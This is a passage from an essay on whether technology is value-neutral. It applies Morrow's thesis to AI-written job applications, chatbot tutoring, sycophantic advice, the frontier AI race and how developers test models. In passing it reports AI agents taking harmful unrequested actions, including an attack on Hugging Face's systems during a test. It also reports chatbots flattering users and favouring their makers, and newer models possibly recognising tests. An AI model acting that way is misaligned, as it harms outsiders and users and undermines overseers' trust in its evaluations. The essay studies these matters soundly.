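This example would not refute Morrow's original formulation, because users who do not realise they are in an echo chamber act in ignorance. The ignorance clause would also cover many accidents. The later chapter therefore seems to attack a weaker version of the thesis, one that attributes results to users' decisions and intentions. According to Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi, Morrow replies to those who blame users' ignorance or weak will that people design technologies for human beings, not ideal creatures.

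Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi object that observations about behaviour cannot prove that technologies have intrinsic value. This is true, but it is an objection to Morrow only if he was trying to prove that they do. They first describe the view Morrow attacks as a claim about consequences, but later present him as inferring that technologies have inner values from the claim that their consequences do not depend on users' intentions. That inference needs a premise connecting consequences with inner values, and their summary does not include one.

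In his 2013 article, Morrow did not claim that technologies have intrinsic value. Both halves of his formulation are about good and bad consequences, and he allows the Nazi gas chambers to count as neutral, which would be bizarre if he were discussing intrinsic value. Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi also take him to believe that technology determines behaviour and that designers bear most of the responsibility. In that article he says only that inventions influence choices, and he gives reasons for leaving inventors mostly free. Morrow's views may have changed, or the title of his chapter may have misled his critics, but either way their criticism does not affect his original argument.

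The argument they prefer also has a gap. On their account, Pitt now holds that "technology" is just a name for collections of connected things that people need for some task, such as the farmers, drivers and shops that supply food. Since technology does not exist as a separate thing, it cannot have values. But Pitt accepts that particular objects exist, and the dispute is about particular objects such as dikes. For these he argues separately that people reveal their values in what they do. A woman who praises honesty but constantly lies does not really value it. A gun reveals no value, because one person can use it to commit murder and another to hunt for food. This works well for guns but less well for dikes, which people use almost only to keep out water.

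### Accepting one formulation and rejecting the other

Pitt's formulation is about what artefacts contain and Morrow's is about what explains their effects, so a person can accept one and reject the other. The table applies the four combinations to a fishery ruined by a new net and to the parkway bridges as Winner describes them.

| Position | The ruined fishery | The parkway bridges |
|---|---|---|
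| Accept both | The skippers were vicious or ignorant. | Moses was racist, but the bridges are only low. |
| Accept Pitt's, reject Morrow's | The net led decent, well-informed skippers to do harm, but it contains no values. | Moses was racist, but the bridges are only low. |
| Reject Pitt's, accept Morrow's | The skippers were vicious or ignorant. | The bridges embody racism, and the harm they do comes from Moses's vicious preferences. |
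| Reject both | The net led decent, well-informed skippers to do harm, whether or not it embodies a value. | The bridges embody racism. |

Someone who accepts Pitt's formulation and rejects Morrow's needs evidence of what happens when people use a product before she can condemn it. Examining its design or its designer's motives is not enough. Her verdict may vary with the circumstances, since the same net might do no harm under a strict fisheries authority. But she never has to say where in the net a value is, and she cannot excuse a harmful product by calling it only a tool.

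A defender of the reverse position can call a bridge racist even if it never kept anybody from the beach, because an artefact can embody a value that nobody puts into effect. But whenever an invention does harm on balance, the defender has to find a vicious preference or ignorance behind it. This is easy with the bridges, because Moses's own preferences count, even though he died in 1981 and the people who run the buses today may be decent. With the Norwegian herring, the defender would have to show that the fishers were vicious or did not know what they were doing, unless the new gear could be shown to have done more good than harm overall.

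## AI tools in the hands of well-meaning users

Morrow drew his counterexamples from fishing grounds and living rooms before chatbots existed. Researchers have since measured how several AI tools affect their users, and the leading AI companies say they are caught in a race they would like to slow.

### Job applications that anyone can write

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how employers can learn about applicants from actions that take the applicants effort or money. Such an action reveals ability if it is easier for able people. Suppose a carefully tailored application improves a programmer's prospects by an amount worth 5 to her. On the same scale, the effort of writing one is a burden of 2 for a good programmer, who quickly sees what the job involves, and 7 for a weak one. Only the good programmer gains by writing one, so an employer who reads a careful application can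 guess that a good programmer sent it.

A chatbot brings both costs close to zero. Everyone can now send a careful application, so employers learn nothing from receiving one. The good programmer loses the 3 she used to gain, and she can't recover it by writing the application herself, which would cost her 2 and produce one that looks like all the others. Sending a careless application would be worse, as long as some employers still read applications. Each applicant therefore has good reason to use the chatbot, though together they make applications uninformative.

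Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs and workers reply with a price and a short written proposal. They studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. An AI model scored more than half of the proposals on how closely they responded to the job description. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a score one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as cutting her price by 26 dollars, at an average price of about 149 dollars. By the spring and summer of 2024, the same difference in score was equivalent to a price cut of only about 15 dollars.

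Employers had been right to pay attention to workers' proposals, because workers who spent longer on one usually tailored it better, and those who made the effort were more likely to complete the job successfully if they got it. In April 2023 the website gave some paying members a button that writes the proposal for them. Among proposals written with this tool, workers had spent *less* time on the better-tailored ones. On the website as a whole, good tailoring no longer predicted that a worker would finish the job.

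To estimate the damage, Galdin and Silbert modelled the pre-ChatGPT market and simulated what would happen if proposals carried no information and nothing else changed. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth by ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. The change also depended on how much a worker needed to earn to make the job worth doing.

| Worker's ability | Lowest fifth by cost of doing the job | Highest fifth by cost of doing the job |
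|---|---|---|
| Top fifth | −14.9% | −24.1% |
| Bottom fifth | +13.8% | +38.6% |

*Simulated change in how often employers hire each kind of worker when proposals become uninformative, from Galdin and Silbert.*

Able workers tended to have higher costs, perhaps because they had better uses for their time. Once employers could not recognise ability, they gave more weight to price, which favoured cheaper workers, who were weaker on average. Wages fell by 5%. Workers' total gains from the market fell by 4%, even though the simulation removed the effort of writing.

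Employers in the simulation came out slightly ahead, by less than 1%, because lower wages made up for the lower ability of the people they hired. That result depends on how crowded the website is. Where few people apply for each job, employers could not count on competition to bring wages down. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026), a theoretical paper, concludes more pessimistically that as applicants differ more in how well they can manipulate their applications, the benefit of screening those applications shrinks towards nothing, whatever rule the employer uses. It also mentions work by Ashlagi and colleagues in which a fairly cheap extra test restores some of the employer's ability to choose.

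Jobs on the website also attracted more applications, with the average rising from 29 before ChatGPT to 63 afterwards. Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers looked at 12 of them before and 17 afterwards. An application's chance of success fell to 45% of its earlier level, so a worker had to send more than twice as many to have the same chance of getting a job. Workers presumably spent some of the time the tools saved on sending more applications. Other things also changed over these years, so the tools may not account for the whole increase.

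In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the introduction of the same button. Only members on certain paid plans could use it, so the researchers could compare them with workers who couldn't. Their data cover 5.8 million applications from January to September 2023. Access to the button helped workers tailor their letters better and seems to have increased their chance of a private conversation with the employer by about 5%, though that estimate is fragile. Across the market, the link between a well-tailored letter and a private conversation weakened by 52%.

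The link weakened for letters written without the button as well as those written with it. This strategic effect left a worker with less to gain from writing her own letter. Employers relied more on workers' records on the website instead, which disadvantages newcomers, who have no record and now have less chance of making up for it with a good letter.

But Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, completed jobs, or wages. They call this result preliminary, and it covers only the first five months after the button appeared. Galdin and Silbert's simulation, by contrast, removes the information in proposals completely, so the two findings do not strictly conflict. The predicted fall in wages is still unconfirmed.

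AI tools also do not always help the people who use them. In two field experiments, *Labor market signals* (2026) found that AI improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters care little about. Some writing assistance seems to do no harm. Cui and colleagues cite an experiment by Wiles and others in which an older kind of writing software helped jobseekers get hired without making employers less satisfied. Software that only corrects mistakes may help employers notice able applicants they would have overlooked because of poor grammar.

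The applicants easily meet Morrow's standard of decency. They want work, and many of them live in countries where English is not the main language. Neither study of Freelancer.com recorded what they expected to happen, but employers changed their behaviour within a month, and an applicant who understood the whole process would still have reason to press the button. It is less clear that the outcome was bad on balance. The simulated loss for workers and employers together is 1%, which leaves out whatever they gain from using AI to do the work itself. The simulation also leaves able workers worse off and weak ones better off, so not everyone would pay to escape this trap, whereas many students would pay to escape TikTok.

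### Companies that would rather not race

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement says that AI systems may soon be able to do AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. It also says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of AI progress. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

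Several signatories added comments that describe a collective action problem. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that going slower would help but that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*, in The Indian Express, quotes his colleague Shantanu Jain at more length. Jain thinks individual companies and countries gain by accelerating as hard as they can, even if humanity does not. Edward Hughes, chief scientist at the firm Inherent, quoted the historian Melvin Kranzberg's remark that technology is "neither good nor bad; nor is it neutral". Hughes added that whether society benefits depends on how many people use AI systems in concert, which is close to Morrow's point about strategic effects.

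Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for the companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and in July a large group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for the others.
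2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some agreements of this kind are legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

The only step Anthropic took alone is the one that a company can take alone without losing too much commercially. Amodei argues that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which implies that a company slowing down alone would sacrifice some.

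What the companies need to slow down depends on why they are racing. Suppose each of two companies gets 3 if both slow down, 2 if both race, and 1 if it slows down alone. If a company would get 4 by racing alone, it does better by racing, whatever its rival does, like a skipper in the ten-boat fishery. A promise to slow down then means little unless somebody penalises the company that breaks it. But if racing alone would bring only 2.5, perhaps because the company's own directors fear what they might build, each company would prefer to slow down if it were sure the other would too. They then need only a reason to trust each other, which evaluators inside both companies could provide.

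Companies that say they would go slower if others did are claiming to be in the second situation, while Jain's comment describes the first. Amodei's proposals have moved towards what the first would require. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines legislation that would include testing, audits, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Either situation is enough for Morrow's argument, because in both, well-informed people with ordinary motives can end up racing when they would all rather not.

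Amodei also believes that competition can make companies safer. When new recruits chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Anthropic asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. In the example, this is like increasing the reward for slowing down. He concedes that the method works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds everyone up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade-off, because it leads other companies to race towards more powerful AI as well as towards standards that he considers far too low.

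Statements by interested parties are weak evidence of what they would do. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed to slow it. A leader might favour a slowdown simply to stay ahead, but rivals with less to gain from that also approved. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk endorsed the call but thought research itself was unlikely to slow, and suggested that companies could keep new capabilities from the public instead.

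Others reject the idea. Alberto's newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance. Trump's reply states the incentive to race without denying that racing is dangerous. The Chinese objection is harder to answer, because Amodei promises his American readers that the United States need not lose its lead in a slowdown, which gives China little reason to join. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes Danny Sawyer of Google, who signed the July statement but thinks that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

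Morrow's formulation is about users. AI companies are makers, but they also use AI to do AI research, and they say this use is getting out of control. They can hardly claim not to know about the danger, since they have published warnings about it themselves, although they disagree about how large it is.

The decency of AI developers is more open to question than that of a skipper or a jobseeker. Morrow counts recklessness as a vice, and someone who thinks his work might cause a catastrophe but carries on for the sake of market share looks reckless. AI companies reply that somebody worse would take their place if they stopped. Amodei writes that not building AI would either deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. That claim is far from certain, and everyone outside the race would bear the risk too.

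It also isn't clear that the race will leave people worse off than if nobody had invented this kind of AI. Amodei doesn't believe it will. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he objects to racing because he thinks a slower pace would be better. Gao, who calls the race "deadly" and thinks survival depends on slowing it, may well believe it will. Both views are forecasts. The race is a good example of people knowingly doing what they would rather not do, but so far it isn't an example of an invention that has done more harm than good.

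### Practising with a chatbot

A pupil who asks a chatbot for the answer to a mathematics problem saves effort but may do worse in the exam. Bastani and colleagues (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2025) tested this with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each of four sessions, a teacher went over a topic and the pupils then practised it with whatever help the researchers had randomly assigned to their class. Afterwards, everyone took an exam on the same material without help.

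Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others had a chatbot that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The rest had a tutoring version whose instructions included the correct solutions, pupils' common mistakes, and a direction to give hints instead of answers.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% higher | No significant difference |

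*Scores compared with those of pupils who had only books and notes, from Bastani and colleagues.*

The pupils who used the ordinary chatbot did not think that they had learned less. They seem to have mistaken getting through the exercises for understanding them. If so, their case falls under the ignorance clause rather than Morrow's second mechanism, in which people give in to present bias, as the woman at the piano does. To show present bias, an experiment would have to tell pupils about the effect, ask them the day before which version they wanted, and then see whether they changed their minds when faced with a hard problem. Allcott and his co-authors did roughly this with phone apps.

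The experiment also showed only limited harm. Pupils took the exam straight after practice, so it didn't measure what they remembered a year later, and a chatbot that made a pupil worse at one topic might help her in other ways. The experiment is much better evidence about design, because both versions used the same AI model and made practice easier, but only the ordinary version lowered exam scores. Comparing the designs, as Morrow recommends, took only four lessons.

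An AI tutor can also improve learning. Kestin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*, compared an AI tutor with a well-taught class in an introductory physics course at Harvard. The 194 students learned more from the tutor, and in less time. Its designers had made it guide students through problems one step at a time, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot that simply gives answers would help. University students who have chosen to study physics may also be better than schoolchildren at resisting short cuts.

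### Advice that flatters

People who quarrel with a friend or partner now often ask a chatbot who was right. Many chatbots are sycophantic, meaning they agree with users and praise them more than the facts justify. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 AI models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or harming somebody.

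Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with a total of 1,604 participants. In one, participants read about a dispute and imagined themselves in it. In the other, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either flattering or not. Those who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or put things right. They also rated these answers as better, trusted the chatbot more, and were more willing to use it again.

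Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, ran three experiments on political opinions with more than 3,000 people. Short conversations with a chatbot that agreed with participants made their opinions more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. Participants enjoyed the agreeable chatbot more and tended to regard it as unbiased.

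Wanting advice after an argument and enjoying it when it is kind are not vicious. As in the Turkish school, the users did not see what was happening to them. People who mistake flattery for a fair opinion are ignorant of the fact that matters, so these experiments do not refute Morrow's formulation either. The experiments would count against Danaher's stricter version, unless the users should have known better.

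It is hard to tell from a single conversation whether the result is bad on balance. Cheng and colleagues measured what people said they intended to do, not whether they later apologised. Some people who blame themselves too readily may also benefit from hearing that they were right. But part of the harm falls on someone who never used the chatbot, the friend who doesn't get an apology.

Developers are in the best position to know about the effect because, unlike their users, they can read the experiments. If users prefer flattery, a company that trains its chatbot on users' ratings will tend to make it more flattering, and a company that makes its chatbot more candid may lose customers to one that doesn't. Developers may then be in a small version of the race that Amodei describes, where each has a reason to offer flattery even if all of them would rather sell honest advice.

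### AI that helps people agree or keep to a plan

The same ability to produce fluent text with little effort can make cooperation easier. In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) asked small groups of people in Britain to write down their opinions on divisive political questions. An AI model drafted a statement that the whole group might accept, the members criticised it, and the model revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. Drafting a compromise takes patience that few people will volunteer, so a tool that makes drafting easier removes one obstacle to agreement, though it doesn't remove the incentive to break the agreement later.

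Galdin and Silbert make a similar distinction about job applications. They suggest that AI spoils communication when people write to persuade, because it lets everyone sound impressive, but may improve it when people write to inform. In a less crowded market, a worker might use a chatbot to explain which kinds of job suit her, and she and the employer would both gain if he believed her.

There is also some evidence that software can help people carry out their own plans. Terblanche and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Artificial Intelligence and Human Coaching Goal Attainment Efficacy*, found that people who had regular sessions with a coaching chatbot made more progress towards their chosen goals than people without a coach, and by the end had done about as well as people with human coaches. The chatbot was simple and followed a script, so it had little opportunity to flatter users or do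 their work for them.

The tutoring version in the Turkish school worked similarly, by withholding the answer that a pupil might be tempted to ask for. The researchers decided which version each class could open at school, but a pupil at home who chooses the tutor on Sunday can switch to an ordinary chatbot on Monday night, when the homework is due.

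## How to evaluate an AI system as a tool

A company that tested the tutoring chatbot only in lessons would find that it did pupils no harm, and would miss the pupil who switches to an ordinary chatbot on Monday night. Developers decide what to look for partly based on how they think AI causes harm. One common classification of AI risks closely resembles Morrow's formulation of the neutrality thesis.

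### Misuse, accidents and structural effects

By 2019, people who worked on AI policy usually divided the risks of AI into misuse, where somebody uses it unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that this division directs attention to the last step in a chain of causes, the person who misused the system or the system that malfunctioned. They proposed a third category, structural risk, for harm that arises because a technology changes people's circumstances and incentives.

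One historical example is the European railways before the First World War. The timetables for moving troops interlocked, so governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them, but on one interpretation, which historians still debate, the timetables helped bring about a war that many governments entered for defensive reasons.

In Morrow's formulation, bad consequences come only from vicious preferences or ignorance. Misuse corresponds to vicious preferences, as when people asked Grok to undress strangers, and accidents correspond to ignorance, as with thalidomide. Structural effects are roughly the bad consequences that the formulation leaves out.

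Some apparent accidents involve no ignorance, so the match is not exact. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount that the car had in fact detected the victim early enough to stop. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. Because they knew the brake was off, a defender of neutrality would have to call them reckless or admit that competition explains part of the harm.

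Negligence is also hard to classify. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a forum post about threats to humanity's survival, one reader places negligence between accident and misuse. Another, Rohin Shah, replies that people blame companies for accidents, as they blamed Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes, whereas calling a failure "structural" suggests nobody in particular was at fault. A careless company might therefore prefer to call its failures structural.

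Not every structural risk counts against the neutrality thesis, either. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* notes that structural risks overlap with misuse and accidents, and that the boundaries are vague. For Morrow's purposes, we have to ask whether the harm would still occur if everyone involved were decent and understood the situation. The harm in the ten-boat fishery would still occur. The war in 1914 might not have, since the governments were unsure of one another's intentions, and a defender of the thesis could therefore attribute it to ignorance.

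Short-sighted choices don't fit the categories of misuse, accident or structural risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe identify a structural risk by asking whether the danger would remain much the same if one person behaved differently. It would in the fishery, but the woman who watches television instead of practising the piano could avoid her loss by practising. She isn't misusing the television, and it hasn't malfunctioned. Someone who checked a product only for those three kinds of risk could overlook her loss.

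More recent classifications are somewhat broader. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which result from widespread use of AI across society. Its systemic risks include effects on jobs and on human autonomy, meaning people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. The pupil who lets a chatbot do her thinking could fit under autonomy. The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm from particular models, so a company that has assessed systemic risk under that law may not have studied effects on jobs or autonomy.

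The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) sorts risks mainly by what they affect. One of its five groups is "social cognition and structural risks", whose effects it describes as accumulating gradually in areas such as employment and education. It treats crime, false information and failures of critical systems as more pressing because they have already done considerable harm.

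### What developers test

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the company's policy for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model Astra had reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them in a wide range of well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction. In August, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework and that new monitoring added about 20% computing overhead.

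OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes precautions for each stage of a model's life. Researchers contain new models in isolated environments. When employees start using a model, the company monitors it closely and tests its alignment, meaning whether it pursues the aims people intended. After release, the company tries to protect against misuse and misalignment.

Testing what a single model can do is an appropriate way to assess the risk of misuse, since one attacker with a capable model may be enough to cause a disaster. But such a test gives the same result whether a thousand people use the model or a billion, so neither the test nor a threshold for dangerous abilities can reveal harm that depends on the number of users. For example, job applications stop being informative when everyone's are good. Developers may study such effects in other ways.

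Rules for a model's behaviour have a similar limitation. OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company reorganised it in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. A chatbot that wrote an honest, well-tailored job application for every programmer who asked might respect all five and still leave programmers worse off as a group. Harm minimisation would not clearly rule out any of the applications, because no single one does noticeable harm.

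Blaming this on neglect alone would be unfair. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the possibility that small losses of autonomy add up across society, but calls it highly speculative and notes that researchers lack methods for measuring such effects.

### Comparing with life before the tool

To tell whether an invention has done harm on balance, we have to compare life with it to life without it. Some AI companies make a narrower comparison by considering a new model's marginal risk, which is how much it adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. This is reasonable when deciding whether to release one more model, but it can hide a gradual increase. If a company accepts any model that adds less than 5 units of some harm, it could release five models in a row that each add 4 units, for a total of 20.

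An ordinary randomised trial can also mislead, because people who have the tool may affect people who don't. Suppose 100 equally able people apply for 20 jobs, and applicants with a writing tool are twice as likely to get one as applicants without it.

| Applicants with the tool | Chance of a job with it | Chance without it | Average chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20.0% | 20% |
| 10 | 36.4% | 18.2% | 20% |
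| 50 | 26.7% | 13.3% | 20% |
| 90 | 21.1% | 10.5% | 20% |
| 100 | 20.0% | – | 20% |

A researcher who gave the tool to a random half of the applicants would find that it doubled their chances of getting a job. That result is true of each applicant, but there are still only 20 jobs, so once everyone has the tool, their chances are the same as before anyone had it. They are worse off if the tool costs anything or stops employers from recognising the best candidates.

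The researcher could avoid the mistake by giving the tool to everyone in some towns and nobody in others, then comparing the towns. Comparing towns where different shares of people have the tool would also show how the effect changes as use spreads. Olken similarly compared Indonesian villages with good and bad television reception, although the differences in reception were due to mountains rather than assigned by researchers.

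The table also shows why a test has to include non-users. When 90 applicants have the tool, the other ten have lost almost half of their original chance of a job, and a survey of users would miss them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of one online labour platform where writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% four months after ChatGPT's release. Some of those writers had presumably never used ChatGPT. National studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect on overall employment, but an average for the whole economy can hide losses in one occupation. Companies have little incentive to look for such losses, because harm to outsiders costs them less when it is slow or hard to trace.

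### Long follow-up and rival designs

Some effects take months to appear. The same report describes a study of clinicians whose ability to detect tumours without AI had fallen by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. A one-day trial would have missed this decline. Whether patients are worse off depends on how much better the clinicians do with AI and how often they have to work without it. It is also hard to tell whether such a decline will last, and long studies are hard to keep current because the products' capabilities improve from month to month.

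Incident reports are a poor substitute for long-term studies. The World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. Even a good reporting system might miss a slow decline in skill or trust, because it records only events that somebody can report. The conference recommends sustained monitoring and early adjustment for effects that build up over time.

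A comparison between rival designs also has to resemble real use. In another study from the safety report, researchers retrained language models to sound warmer. The warmer versions were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as the originals on standard tests. A company that relied on those tests would have judged both versions equally accurate. Even a realistic comparison will miss strategic effects if it covers only one user at a time.

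A developer could combine these requirements by releasing a product in some regions earlier than others, much as Berlusconi's channels reached Italian towns in different years. This would be easier for a school tutor than for a general chatbot, which people can use from anywhere to compete for jobs anywhere. People in the later regions would also miss any benefits while they waited. The safety report calls the wider problem an "evidence dilemma": governments may adopt useless or harmful rules if they act early, but may leave people exposed if they wait.

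### Agents that do what nobody asked

All of these tests treat an AI system as something that people use. In his IEET essay, Danaher says the idea that technology is neutral is appealing because, for most of history, a person had to conceive, build and use a technology before it had any effect. There was always a person to share the blame, and he thinks this made it easy to suppose that people should take *all* of it.

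In August 2026, OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on AI agents that had taken harmful actions nobody requested. Read literally, Morrow's ignorance clause covers such cases. The people who started the agents had a decent aim and didn't know what would follow, like a doctor who prescribed thalidomide. The harm still results from human ignorance, even though the system found its own way to cause it.

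This defence weakens once such cases are public. Suppose each run of an agent is worth 1 to a firm, but one run in a thousand goes wrong and does 2,000 worth of harm to outsiders. The average harm is 2 per run, so the agent does more harm than good. A firm that has read about earlier failures may know this and be unsure only about which run will go wrong. That is a weak excuse, just as we wouldn't excuse a drunk driver for not knowing which journey would end in a crash.

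A defender of neutrality could call the firm reckless, and would often be right. But if a firm that stopped using agents would lose its customers to rivals that kept using them, it would be more like a skipper whose neighbours are overfishing, and the defender would face the same difficulty as with the fishery.

Agents also differ from a saw or a net because a user's instructions leave much undecided. OpenAI's revised Model Spec requires models to understand what people intend and value, rather than simply follow instructions literally. According to CNA, OpenAI admits that its current models do not yet fully meet the new guidelines. An agent's training therefore helps determine the means it uses to pursue a user's goal, and the user may have no chance to approve them.

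A system can find a harmful route to an assigned goal without wanting the harm, so finding one doesn't show that an agent has preferences of its own. The attack on Hugging Face does not show whether the agents involved wanted anything. If they did, blaming them would mean blaming the technology, but Morrow's argument doesn't depend on this.

### Leanings that come with the tool

People also call a source of information neutral when they mean it is impartial. The Chinese company DeepSeek uses the word in the older sense when it says, "The technology itself is neutral; risks arise from its practical application." *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) quotes this sentence above an experiment testing whether chatbots favour the companies that made them.

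Finke and Casper asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 unfavourable news stories about those companies, using 25 wordings. Other AI models graded how favourable the answers were. In one extreme example, a user shows Grok a post about Grok consulting Musk's opinions before answering a question on Israel and Gaza, and asks whether to treat xAI differently. Grok replies that no change is needed and praises xAI for its openness.

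Finke and Casper used a scale on which 0 means that a company's models show no special favour in their answers about its own controversies. A score of 1 would mean that their answers were entirely favourable about their maker and entirely unfavourable about other companies. Models from xAI scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Finke and Casper found no evidence of favouritism in models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. They point out that no usable model could come near 1, so the scores may understate the effect.

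The tests can't show where the favouritism comes from. A company might have trained it in deliberately, or produced it by accident, for instance by using its employees' writings as training material. A model might also have developed it without anyone building it in. The newest models from the four companies showed the least favouritism, which could be a real improvement or could mean they were better at recognising a test.

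A person who asks a chatbot whether to trust its maker usually doesn't know about such a leaning, so the ignorance clause covers her if she gets bad advice. But the leaning weakens the comparison with a hammer, which is equally useful for any house its owner wants to build. The maker's interests affect the chatbot's answers whatever the user wants. A single user would hardly notice the effect, which showed up only in a large statistical comparison, but every copy of the model has the same leaning, and hundreds of millions of people may get its answers.

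The experiment also bears on Pitt's demand that his critics identify a value from the artefact, because Finke and Casper detected the favouritism by examining what the models produce. Pitt could reply that the value belongs to the company, but that would be harder to defend if nobody there had intended or foreseen the favouritism.

Evaluating a system's political leanings also requires deciding what would count as impartial. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that a chatbot can only approximate impartiality, because a moderate answer is itself a political position and refusing to take a position tends to help whichever side is already stronger. They suggest approximations such as presenting every reasonable view and having many models with different leanings in use.

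*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure the political neutrality of an AI system's answers. The method discards any answer if another would win more approval from one side without losing any from the other. The most neutral of the remaining answers is the one with the smallest gap in approval between the sides. For example, suppose three answers about gun control score 80 and 50, 70 and 68, and 40 and 40 with supporters and opponents. The method discards the third, although it has no gap, because both sides prefer the second. The second is the most neutral because its gap is 2 points, while the first's is 30.

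When 7,434 Americans rated answers on 20 divisive issues, the usual answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama won more approval on average from the liberal side, but Grok's did not. Answers that gave each side a short paragraph did much better. The two sides' approval of them differed by less than 5% on average, and people liked them only slightly less than answers that argued for their own side.

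Designers can therefore measure a political leaning and reduce it. But people can approve of an inaccurate answer, and Stray and colleagues deliberately chose questions about values rather than facts. Even a perfectly balanced chatbot could make job applications uninformative, so this kind of impartiality is no evidence for the neutrality thesis.

### The case for still calling it a tool

The best reason to keep calling AI systems tools is that it keeps people accountable. If we blame an AI agent for harm, the company that trained it and the customer who gave it access to a bank account may seem like bystanders, yet nobody can fine the agent or make it compensate a victim. Lorenz made much the same objection when news outlets reported that Grok had apologised.

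It is already difficult to decide who should be held responsible when an AI system causes harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that harm can be hard to trace to a particular design choice, and that developers, application builders, the firms that deploy a system and its users all share responsibility. It is uncertain whether existing liability law is adequate for such cases. The World Internet Conference recommends dividing responsibility according to who actually controls the model, its permissions and its applications. On that principle, if a firm let an agent spend money without approval, the firm would be responsible for granting that permission and the developer for how it had trained the agent.

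People can be responsible for things that are not tools. A dog acts on its own, but its owner may have to pay if it bites someone, and an employer may have to pay for an employee's mistake. A court could hold a company liable for an AI agent's actions without deciding whether the agent is a tool. Calling an AI system a tool does some harm if it leads people to assume that only the user can be at fault, or that the product needs no testing because it just does what people ask.

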